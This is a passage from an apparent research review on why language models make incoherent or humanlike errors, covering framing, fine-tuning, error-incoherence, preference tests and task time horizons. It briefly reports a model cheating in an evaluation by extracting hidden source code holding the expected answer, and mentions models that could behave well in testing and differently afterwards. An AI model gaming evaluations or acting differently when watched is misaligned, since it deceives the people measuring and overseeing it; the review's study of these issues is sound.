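*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that researchers should examine the training data closely before they interpret this kind of performance. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) cautions that human-like answers do not show human-like processes. Both warnings count against treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. They matter less for the question of incoherence, because a model that reproduces human contradictions is incoherent whatever process produces them. But Binz and colleagues designed Centaur to copy people, whereas developers of assistants usually want correct answers.

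### Errors that people do not share

Copying human text should produce errors that resemble human ones. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues looked for errors unlike human ones. They reasoned that a network trained to predict text would do better when the right answer is a common string of words, even in tasks where this should make no difference. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A person who shifts every letter back can decode an unusual sentence as reliably as an ordinary one.

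The effect makes sense if the model's calculation is unreliable. Suppose the calculation favours the right letter over a wrong one by nine to one, but the wrong letter would make the sentence 20 times more likely in ordinary text. A model that combines the two will favour the wrong letter by 20 to nine and choose it 69 per cent of the time. If the calculation favoured the right letter by a thousand to one, the error rate would be 2 per cent. The bias towards common text comes from pretraining, but how many errors it causes depends on how well the model can calculate.

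McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length. It decoded 92 per cent of messages when the answer was the most probable kind of text and 47 per cent when it was the least probable. It also wrote more reasoning before improbable answers. It had much less trouble with rare tasks than earlier models had. For example, it correctly formed 99.9 per cent of acronyms from the second letters of words, against 100 per cent from first letters. But on a harder version of an alphabetical sorting task, it did better at normal order than at reverse order.

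These figures are two years old, so they are weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. But newer models show the same dependence on calculation in other tasks. According to *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.5 makes the best possible decisions in simple probability problems with reasoning set to medium, but makes large errors with reasoning off. The network is the same in both cases, so the difference is good evidence of a limit on computation.

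A model may also change its choice when the order of the options changes. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models and 360 people choices between gambles, varying the order of the options and whether the wording mentioned gains or losses. Conversational models, which had no special training in mathematical reasoning, reacted strongly to both changes. People and reasoning models reacted much less.

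The conversational models showed a larger framing effect than people do, whereas a perfect imitator would show one of the same size. The models also differed from people in other ways, and the highest correlation with human choices among the leading models was 0.42. Simple copying therefore can't account for their behaviour, although the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, which the researchers picked because people depart from expected utility on them.

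Some models err in the opposite direction from people. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models on 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and one designed to trigger the bias. Scores ranged from 1, the largest possible shift in the human direction, to −1, the largest in the opposite direction. Anchoring averaged +0.16 and framing averaged −0.34. The other four biases also averaged below zero, but these averages were unreliable because each bias had only five scenarios.

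A model that shows a reversed framing effect is still incoherent, because its answer depends on wording that should not matter. Kraishan suggests that training on people's preferences between answers may have made the models overcorrect. If so, this inconsistency comes from an attempt to remove a human bias.

Reasoning models also showed the reversal, although such models hardly reacted to framing in the experiment by Ge and colleagues. The gambles in that experiment either stated every payoff and probability or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs, so a model could calculate or estimate which was worth more. The management scenarios mostly call for judgement, and there may be nothing to calculate. This could explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models and measures.

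### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model by training it further on smaller sets of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. If a bias comes from the pretraining text, it should be present before fine-tuning and remain when the fine-tuning examples are changed.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this on two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The table shows the models' scores for two biases before and after their usual fine-tuning, on the same scale from −1 to 1. The certainty effect is the extra weight people give to a sure outcome. Belief bias is people's tendency to let a believable conclusion sway their judgement of an argument's validity.

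| Bias | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Fine-tuning may have caused this, because almost all the scores were close to zero beforehand. But a pretrained model may not yet respond to a question by answering it, and random answers would hide any bias it had.

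The researchers therefore exchanged the fine-tuning data, a method they call cross-tuning, so that each model also learned from the other's examples. They trained each of the four combinations three times, with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases. For the biases on which the two models had moved in opposite directions, most cross-tuned versions kept the direction of their pretrained network.

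Pretraining mattered more than fine-tuning data. Across all 32 biases, models built on different pretrained networks were 12 per cent further apart on average than models built on the same one, while models with different fine-tuning data were only 4 per cent further apart than those with the same data. Another measure of grouping, which can reach 1, was 0.104 for groups based on pretraining, 0.028 for groups based on fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random groups, so even the pretraining groups overlapped heavily. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

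This is evidence about when biases arise, but it can't show whether a model copied them from human text or has them because of its own limits. Pretraining determines both what text a network has learned from and much of what it can compute. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures. If one of them is bad at comparing probabilities, that weakness will persist when the examples change, just as a copied habit would.

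Fine-tuning can also add biases copied from people. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that many developers train models to produce answers that human raters prefer, and those raters have biases.

### Giving the same model an easier question

If a model contradicts itself because a calculation is too hard for it, making the calculation easier should help. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) describes scenarios in which two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, showed framing effects. When the same kind of choice was presented as pure mathematics, both models answered every time that the options were equal. Both could find the right answer, but did not apply that ability when the problem was presented as a story.

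In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in advice about medicine, money, careers and law. They wrote 240 decisions and gave each one four different chances of success. They worded every version in two ways, as a chance of success and as the matching chance of failure, such as a 60 per cent chance of success and a 40 per cent chance of failure. Seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

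The answer changed with the wording in 32.4 per cent of cases, though only 0.6 per cent of all cases switched between yes and no. Of the changes, 92 per cent went from yes to uncertain or from uncertain to no when the wording mentioned failure, so the models became more discouraging, as people tend to. GPT-5 changed its answer in 33 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 23 per cent, so the problem was not confined to weak models.

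In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues put the probabilities into one standard form, and the share of changed answers fell from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent. Converting a 40 per cent chance of failure into a 60 per cent chance of success takes one subtraction, which all these models can do, so a lack of capacity is an unlikely cause. The models may have learned from human text that talk of failure goes with advice against an action, or they may never check whether another wording would change the answer. More reasoning would help only if a model used some of it for that check.

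The results for anchoring are similar. Kraishan varied the limit on how much the models could reason and measured how much they did. Claude Haiku 4.5's average rose from zero to about 620 tokens (pieces of text), but its overall susceptibility to bias did not fall. None of the models became reliably less prone to anchoring with more reasoning. When Kraishan told them to restate every number in the question before answering, anchoring fell in all five scenarios. The reduction was only about a tenth of the effect and could be due to chance. The longest reasoning in the study averaged only about 3,400 tokens per scenario, so much longer reasoning might still reduce the bias.

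### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers train reasoning models partly on problems in mathematics and programming, where software can check whether an answer is right. This training discourages copied biases that lead to wrong answers on those problems, but biases that never affect whether an answer is right can remain.

The results for gambles fit this pattern. The choices of the leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an agent that always takes the higher average payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people. Ge and colleagues saw a similar gap between open models that started from the same pretrained network, one trained for conversation and the other for reasoning.

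But when they compared versions saved at different stages of training, they found no systematic effect from the stage that rewards checkable answers. They suspect the difference arises earlier, when the models learn from example answers. If so, the reasoning models became more coherent partly by imitating better examples, since imitation preserves human contradictions only when the examples contain them.

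A program cannot check whether a loan decision is correct. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) compares how two models built from the same pretrained network handle loan applications. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, was trained on checkable answers, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had ordinary fine-tuning. Both treated applicants differently by race or ethnicity, with average effects of 0.021 and 0.027. Only QwQ-32B favoured women, and only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct favoured a formal writing style.

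The models almost never mentioned race or ethnicity when explaining these decisions, so longer explanations would not necessarily expose the bias. Its persistence fits copying from human text better than a shortage of computation, since ignoring an applicant's race takes no calculation.

### One model, several characters

A model could also be inconsistent because it plays different characters. Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that language models learn many characters from pretraining and take on different ones in conversation. If a model answers one question as a cautious accountant and the next as a keen gambler, its choices may conflict even though each character is coherent. This can happen without the model copying a person's contradictions or making a calculation error.

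Suppose a model learns from three equally common kinds of people, who rank three holidays as ABC, BCA and CAB. As with the job candidates, A over B, B over C and C over A each have two-thirds support. If the model always gives the most common answer, its preferences will be circular, although nobody it learned from had circular preferences. More computation would let it predict each majority more reliably, but its preferences would still be circular. Telling it to answer as one particular person throughout should make them consistent.

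*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements about the world, from least to most desirable, and asked models to choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose a statement as the versions become more desirable. Across 16 model set-ups, an average of 59.5 per cent of the series passed this test.

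With reasoning off, the average was 68 per cent for statements about life and species, but about 40 per cent for religion and for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce contradictions in their training text, and that this text contradicts itself more on subjects where people disagree. The comparison is uncertain because it uses only four sets of statements about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

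Disagreement between people would not be enough to produce these failures either. If the same mixture of characters judged all seven versions, each character would like a better version at least as much as a worse one, and so would the mixture. The model must also change character, or otherwise change its standards, in response to small differences in wording.

Fine-tuning might make a model more consistent by settling it into a single character, but the same study does not clearly show this. GLM-4.5 passed 10.1 per cent of the time after pretraining alone and 79.5 per cent after further training. However, the researchers scored the pretrained version on the probabilities it gave to each answer, and the other on its choices. A tiny dip in probability counts as a failure, even though it often would not change any choice. On a measure that tolerates small dips, the two versions scored almost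 the same (0.964 and 0.957, where 1 is perfect).

### How much each cause explains

Some of these experiments put rough bounds on how much inconsistency extra computation can repair, though they don't show what percentage comes from each cause. On the series of statements, switching on reasoning cut failures by about 29 per cent in GPT-5.4 and 44 per cent in GPT-5.4 Nano, its smallest version. In GLM-4.5, however, failures rose from 20.5 to 29.3 per cent of the series.

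Even the reductions do not measure the effect of limited computation alone. Reasoning may have carried out a calculation that a quick answer left out, overridden a habit copied from human text, or kept the model in one character for longer. The failures that remained could come from copying or from problems that needed still more reasoning.

To separate copying from limits, researchers would have to vary the text and the computing power independently. They could pretrain networks of several sizes on ordinary text, and matching networks on text with fewer contradictions. A framing effect would be copied if it appeared only with ordinary text and grew with network size, whereas it would come from limits if it appeared with both kinds of text and shrank with size. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different collections of text but judged it too costly, so they swapped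 the fine-tuning data instead.

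## What happens to coherence when language models are larger or reason longer

Developers can give a language model more compute by building a larger network or by raising its reasoning budget, the amount of test-time compute it may use for one answer. Users can ask the same question many times and combine the answers. Models also reason for longer on some attempts than on others, even when the budget is the same. It matters which of these a study measures, because they can have opposite effects on coherence.

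### The share of error that comes from variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models that get something wrong do so in the same way each time. They put each question to a model repeatedly and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions:

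error-incoherence = total variance / total error

It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose a model writes code for the same task many times, and its code passes a test with probability p. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the right result is 1 and the error is 1 − p. This error is the sum of a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p), so variance makes up a fraction p of the error.

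| Model | Passes | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Small | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| Large | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The large model fails an eighth as often as the small one. Its bias and variance are both lower, but its error-incoherence is much higher because bias has fallen more. Across many tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt would have passed on another try.

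This is a much narrower idea than expected-utility coherence, because the measure never compares answers to different questions. A forecaster who predicts rain in the desert every day has an error-incoherence of zero. The courier's clerk would also score zero if the right answers were fixed and she always gave the same wrong ones, even if her two answers about one parcel added up to 118 per cent.

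### Long reasoning and large budgets

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming problems, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice tests, they also varied the worked examples before each question, so the variance includes any effect of those examples. These models are more than a year old, so the trends matter more than the exact levels.

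The models' error-incoherence tended to be higher the longer they reasoned, across science, programming and safety questions. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

Models reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the group with more reasoning. In programming, they found the same difference between attempts with many actions and attempts with few.

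This comparison removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. Critics have pointed out that only one or two of the possible answers may have a short argument that sounds plausible, while any of them can have a long one. Long attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering. A model may also reason longer on attempts where it gets stuck.

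Changing the reasoning budget is a better test of whether longer reasoning causes incoherence, because models may reason longer when questions are harder. On the science questions, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning always made models less consistent, larger budgets should have increased error-incoherence.

Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help models notice mistakes and go back. They looked for signs of this by counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" while reasoning. In the science test, how often it did so had no clear relation to error-incoherence. In the general-knowledge test, errors were less consistent on questions where the word appeared more often, and the pattern was similar across model sizes. Writing "Wait" may indicate doubt more than successful correction.

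### When extra reasoning makes answers worse

Reasoning for longer does not help with every task. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed questions on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. One type began with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", added irrelevant statements about probabilities or pieces of computer code, and then asked how many fruits there were, to which the answer was always two.

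With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly. As its reasoning budget grew, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent with the probability statements and about 80 per cent with the code. OpenAI's o3 was stable with the probability statements and improved with the code. DeepSeek R1 did not get worse with larger budgets. But when it chose its own reasoning length, its accuracy on questions with five distracting statements was 70 per cent on the shortest attempts and 30 per cent on the longest.

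The models' written reasoning suggests a cause. The models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the distracting details as if they had to use everything in the question. This habit usually helps on exam questions, because most of them include only the numbers needed for the answer. Extra reasoning gives a model more opportunities to apply the habit to questions where it doesn't help.

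The model o3 made a different mistake when a trivial question resembled a famous mathematical paradox, and it became more accurate as the researchers added distractions. They suspect that the distractions hid the resemblance, so o3 was less likely to treat the question as the difficult problem it had seen before.

Logic-grid puzzles, which require combining many clues, showed the same contrast as the science questions. When models chose how long to reason, most were less accurate on their longer attempts, but larger reasoning budgets improved the accuracy of some models, including Opus 4 and o3-mini.

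Gema and colleagues had to look for tasks that extra reasoning would harm. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Some gave more weight to plausible but misleading facts when they reasoned longer, but showing them a few solved examples largely corrected this.

Training can also change how longer reasoning affects performance. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that longer reasoning sharply reduced an audio model's performance before its developers trained it with rewards for good reasoning as well as right answers, and improved it afterwards. The best version peaked at 77.1 per cent with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, so this is weak evidence about models that write thousands.

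### Larger networks

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a guide to difficulty. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy rose fastest with size on the hardest questions.

On easy questions, the larger models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although this trend was noisy. As size increased, bias shrank at a similar rate in every group of questions, but variance shrank more slowly on hard questions and so made up more of the remaining error. The Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families gave similar results, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Reasoning length predicted a model's error-incoherence better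 than its size did.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. At each step, a network received its current position and predicted the next move. After 2,048 moves, larger networks were closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. They conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out a long series of moves reliably.

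However, the networks always made the move they rated most probable, so a second run from the same position would have ended in the same place. The variance in this experiment therefore measures how unevenly the networks performed across 4,096 starting positions, not whether they changed their answer to a repeated question.

As further evidence, Hägele and colleagues include Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey of people's impressions of intelligence and coherence. Four volunteers listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, living things, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

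The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas. They had to judge both how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A simple creature scores well on the first standard because it does so few things, while a large company may pursue many goals effectively and still look incoherent.

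The choice of examples may also have created part of the pattern for institutions. Suppose only very clever or very single-minded organisations become famous. Famous organisations that are not very clever must then be very single-minded, so the two qualities will seem opposed among famous organisations even if they are unrelated among organisations in general.

### Averaging repeated answers

Asking the same question many times and averaging the answers has a more predictable effect. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer each science question 320 times, each time giving probabilities for the possible answers, and averaged these in groups of up to 32. As expected from statistical theory, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged.

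Suppose a model's answers have a bias² of 0.04 and a variance of 0.12.

| Answers averaged | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.120 | 0.160 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.030 | 0.070 | 43% |
| 32 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.044 | 9% |

The first three extra answers remove more error than the next 28. Adding more answers can't bring the error below 0.04, because that part comes from bias.

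Averaging over repeated attempts is also hard when a model acts in the world. If an agent deletes a file, it usually can't go back and repeat the task. It could compare several plans before acting, but that would not correct mistakes it makes while carrying out the chosen plan.

### Whether the measure says anything about goals

Based on their results, Hägele and colleagues suggest that when advanced AI systems fail at hard tasks, the failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

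Critics object that the ratio is a poor measure of this. A model whose code passes a test 999 times in 1,000 has an error-incoherence of 99.9 per cent, yet it is almost perfect at pursuing the goal of passing. Varied behaviour can also be the best strategy. A good rock-paper-scissors player is deliberately unpredictable, and a measure that treated one move as correct would count this skill as variance. By contrast, a broken program that always prints the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of zero.

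The critics also distinguish inability from a wrong goal. A small network that always ends up in the wrong part of the bowl has a large bias, but it may be unable to reach the right part. They think the original abstract overemphasized the settings where error-incoherence rose with size, since it fell or stayed level in most settings.

In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues say they want to know what errors look like, separately from how often they occur. They also reply that a consistent hidden goal would show up as bias, because the model would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. But a test can detect that bias only if it gives the model a reason to act on the goal. A model that behaved well during testing and differently afterwards would show neither bias nor variance in the test.

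The researchers accepted some of the criticism. They now call their measure "error-incoherence" to distinguish it from other kinds of coherence, and the blog post describes the measure's relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent". They also say that their method needs tasks with clear right answers, and that a model may still coherently pursue a bad goal if its training rewarded that goal.

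The amount of variance matters more than its share of the error for the argument from human limits to coherent AI. In the programming example, variance is zero when the model always fails, highest when it passes half the time, and zero again when it always passes. A model that improves at a fixed task may therefore become less consistent before it becomes more consistent. It will be least consistent on tasks at the limit of its ability, so its consistency in practice depends partly on whether people give it harder tasks as it improves.

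### Preferences over 500 outcomes

Tests of preferences come closer to measuring expected-utility coherence, because they compare a model's answers with one another and need no right answer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which outcome they preferred in pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the results, so a model that always chose the first outcome listed would count as indifferent.

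They then looked for a utility scale that would explain the choices. Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ and a random variation σ, so the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and each has a σ of 1, the model should choose the better one 76 per cent of the time.

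This utility scale predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also had more definite preferences and fewer circular ones. In the largest, the chance that preferences among three outcomes were circular fell below 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This share grew with model size, but the measured preferences still did not explain many choices.

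These trends do not isolate the effect of network size. The study compared models from different developers and often ranked them by their scores on a general-knowledge test. A higher-scoring model may be larger, but it may also have had more or better training.

When choosing between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, larger models also followed a hyperbolic curve more closely, a human pattern that can lead to contradictions over time. Suppose a model divides each sum by 1 + 0.2 × the number of months it has to wait. It values $1,100 in a month at $917, so it takes $1,000 now. But it values $1,000 in 12 months at $294 and $1,100 in 13 months at $306, so it prefers to wait for the larger sum. If it used the same curve a year later, it would take the $1,000 instead. The researchers did not test for such reversals, but a network that imitates people more accurately could plausibly acquire them.

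### Better versions that lose more often

Ajayi and colleagues argue that fitting a utility scale to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test of coherence. In their own test, a series is seven versions of a statement, each better than the last. A model fails a series if it is ever less likely to choose a version than the one before it. The table shows how reasoning changed the pass rate. It also shows the share of series in which the model's choices had a statistically clear trend across the versions.

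| Model | Passes, reasoning off | Passes, reasoning on | Clear trend, off | Clear trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

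Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, and Nano with reasoning passed more often than the full-size model without it. Performance did not rise steadily with size, since Mini, the middle size, did best both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, passed 60.0 per cent of its series without reasoning, slightly more than the full-size GPT-5.4 did with it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that developers may train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, and that this could make the smaller models more coherent. If so, we can learn little about the effect of size alone by comparing models within a family.

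With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 chose the better of two versions of the same statement 99 per cent of the time when it compared them directly, but it contradicted that ranking when it compared the versions with something else. The failures therefore do not come from an inability to identify the better version.

The pass rates may overstate the benefit of reasoning, though. The share of series with a clear trend fell in all six models when reasoning was on. A model that rejects every version of a statement passes the test, because its choices never move in the wrong direction. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its choices changed little from one version to the next. That can be sensible, since no improvement to someone's lunch should outweigh a cure for a disease. But some of the gain may come from models giving the same answer throughout a series, and the pass rate does not distinguish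 this from greater sensitivity to which version is better.

### Why the two studies can differ

The studies conflict less than they appear to. In the stricter study, a series passes only if it holds at six steps in a row. If each step independently has a 92 per cent chance of holding, only about 61 per cent of series will pass, which is close to the average of 59.5 per cent across all the models. Most individual steps can therefore hold even when many series fail.

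Neighbouring versions of one statement also differ much less in value than three outcomes picked at random from 500. Random outcomes are often far enough apart that a model with rough preferences can rank them consistently. And when Mazeika and colleagues checked how well a utility scale predicted choices, they counted only which outcome the model usually chose. If the model went from choosing an outcome 90 per cent of the time to 80 per cent, that score would not change, but the drop would fail the stricter test.

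The studies also covered different ranges of ability. Mazeika and colleagues included much weaker models, and scale may bring large improvements at first and smaller, less regular ones among models that are already capable. Together, the results support the claim that more capable models have more orderly preferences over very different outcomes, but they give much less support to the claim that larger models' preferences stay orderly when options are close.

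### Lotteries, Allais choices and probabilities

Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utility a model assigned to a lottery with the average utility of its prizes. An agent whose preferences fit expected utility theory should value both equally. The gap was smaller in more capable models, both when the question stated the probabilities and when the model had to estimate them. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to an average of the utilities of individual candidates winning.

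A small gap does not rule out the Allais choices. Suppose a model gives utilities of 0 to nothing, 0.9 to $1 million and 1 to $5 million. The four options in the Allais example then have these values:

| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| A: $1M for certain | 0.900 |
| B: 89% chance of $1M, 10% chance of $5M | 0.901 |
| C: 11% chance of $1M | 0.099 |
| D: 10% chance of $5M | 0.100 |

A coherent model with these utilities would choose B and D. A model with the same utilities that overvalued the certain million by only 0.002 would choose A and D, as many people do. A test that reports the average gap could miss such a small error.

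The leading reasoning models in the gambling experiment by Ge and colleagues mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff. An agent that always does this chooses B and D, so those models might well avoid the contradiction. Unfamiliar prizes and probabilities would test this better than the original Allais problem, which is so famous that a model could recall the coherent answer from its training text.

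Coherent probabilities can mislead in another way. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) asked four small models whether a set of facts implied a statement and, separately, whether it implied the opposite. Consistent facts cannot imply both, so the two probabilities of "yes" should not add up to more than 100 per cent. A model can therefore assign 10 per cent to each without contradicting itself, but not 70 per cent.

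Qwen2.5-3B exceeded the limit by an average of 2.5 percentage points, but it gave a clear verdict on only 7.4 per cent of the 204 problems. TinyLlama-1.1B gave a verdict on 79.4 per cent and exceeded the limit on every problem. A ranking by contradictions alone would favour Qwen, even though it rarely gives a clear verdict. These models have at most about 3 billion parameters, so the results are little evidence of how often current systems contradict themselves. But the same problem can affect tests of any model, including the preference test, which a model can pass by rejecting every version.

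## Whether AI resources grow faster than the tasks AI systems are given

How often a model contradicts itself depends on both its computing power and its tasks, and people tend to give better models harder tasks. If the demands of those tasks grow as fast as the compute, an AI system could remain as short of resources as a person is, even with far more computing power than a brain.

### Human limits and their machine counterparts

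Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces many features of human thought to limited time, computation and communication. A person has less than a million hours of experience to learn from in a lifetime, and one brain of fixed capacity. People can't copy the contents of one brain into another, so they rely on language and teaching.

Machines need not share these limits, though today's systems have others. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from more than 400 billion tokens of text, which would take over 5,000 years to speak at 150 words a minute. Developers can add processors when a problem is hard, and they can copy what one system has learned into another.

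The time a user will wait limits how long an AI system can work on a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent in simulated tests of computer use at roughly 40 minutes a task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes. Astra could use the roughly 35 minutes it saves to check its work for contradictions, but only if the user will wait as long as before.

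Learning time is also limited once training ends. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton objects that a deployed language model's "weights never change", however many people it talks to. Some products save notes between sessions, but the model has to reread them each time, and they take up space in its context, the amount of text it can process at once.

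Price is the main limit on computation, and it partly reflects the energy the chips use. Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $51.41 per task on GDPx, a test of long professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, according to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir.

Copies of a model can communicate easily while they are identical, but once they start work, each copy reads different files and takes different actions. If ten copies have each read 100,000 tokens, one copy would have to read a million tokens to have all their information. They can exchange summaries instead, but a summary may leave out the detail on which two copies disagree.

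### Resources relative to the task

Whether such limits matter depends on the task. Suppose an agent has ten options at every step and compares all possible plans. A task of ten steps has 10¹⁰ plans, and a task of twenty steps has 10²⁰. At a billion plans a second, the shorter task takes ten seconds and the longer one about 3,200 years. A thousand times more compute lets the agent plan only three more steps in the same time. If its owner also moves it from ten-step tasks to twenty-step ones, comparing all the plans takes longer than it did before the upgrade.

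Griffiths argues that people divide problems into subgoals because their computation is limited, and that an agent with enough computation could plan all the way to the final goal. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube need around 50 moves and use subgoals such as completing one side. Computers have found a solution of at most 20 moves from every position and store these solutions in a gigantic table. A machine can therefore have enough resources to solve a cube without subgoals and still need them to run a company.

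### The length of tasks that models complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50 or 80 per cent. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

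OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. METR's task lengths, which double every four months, grow by about 19 per cent a month. By this rough comparison, spending on agents at OpenAI grew faster than task lengths, at least in that month. But researchers may have started more tasks instead of spending more on each one.

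The horizons are uncertain too. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

Models also do worse when a task calls for judgement and no program can check the result. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

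AI agents' time horizons are much shorter on real work than METR's chart suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from OpenAI's and Google's own data that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long generally skilled programmers take, and an expert in the particular field might need as little as a tenth of that time. Correcting for this still leaves at least a threefold difference. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

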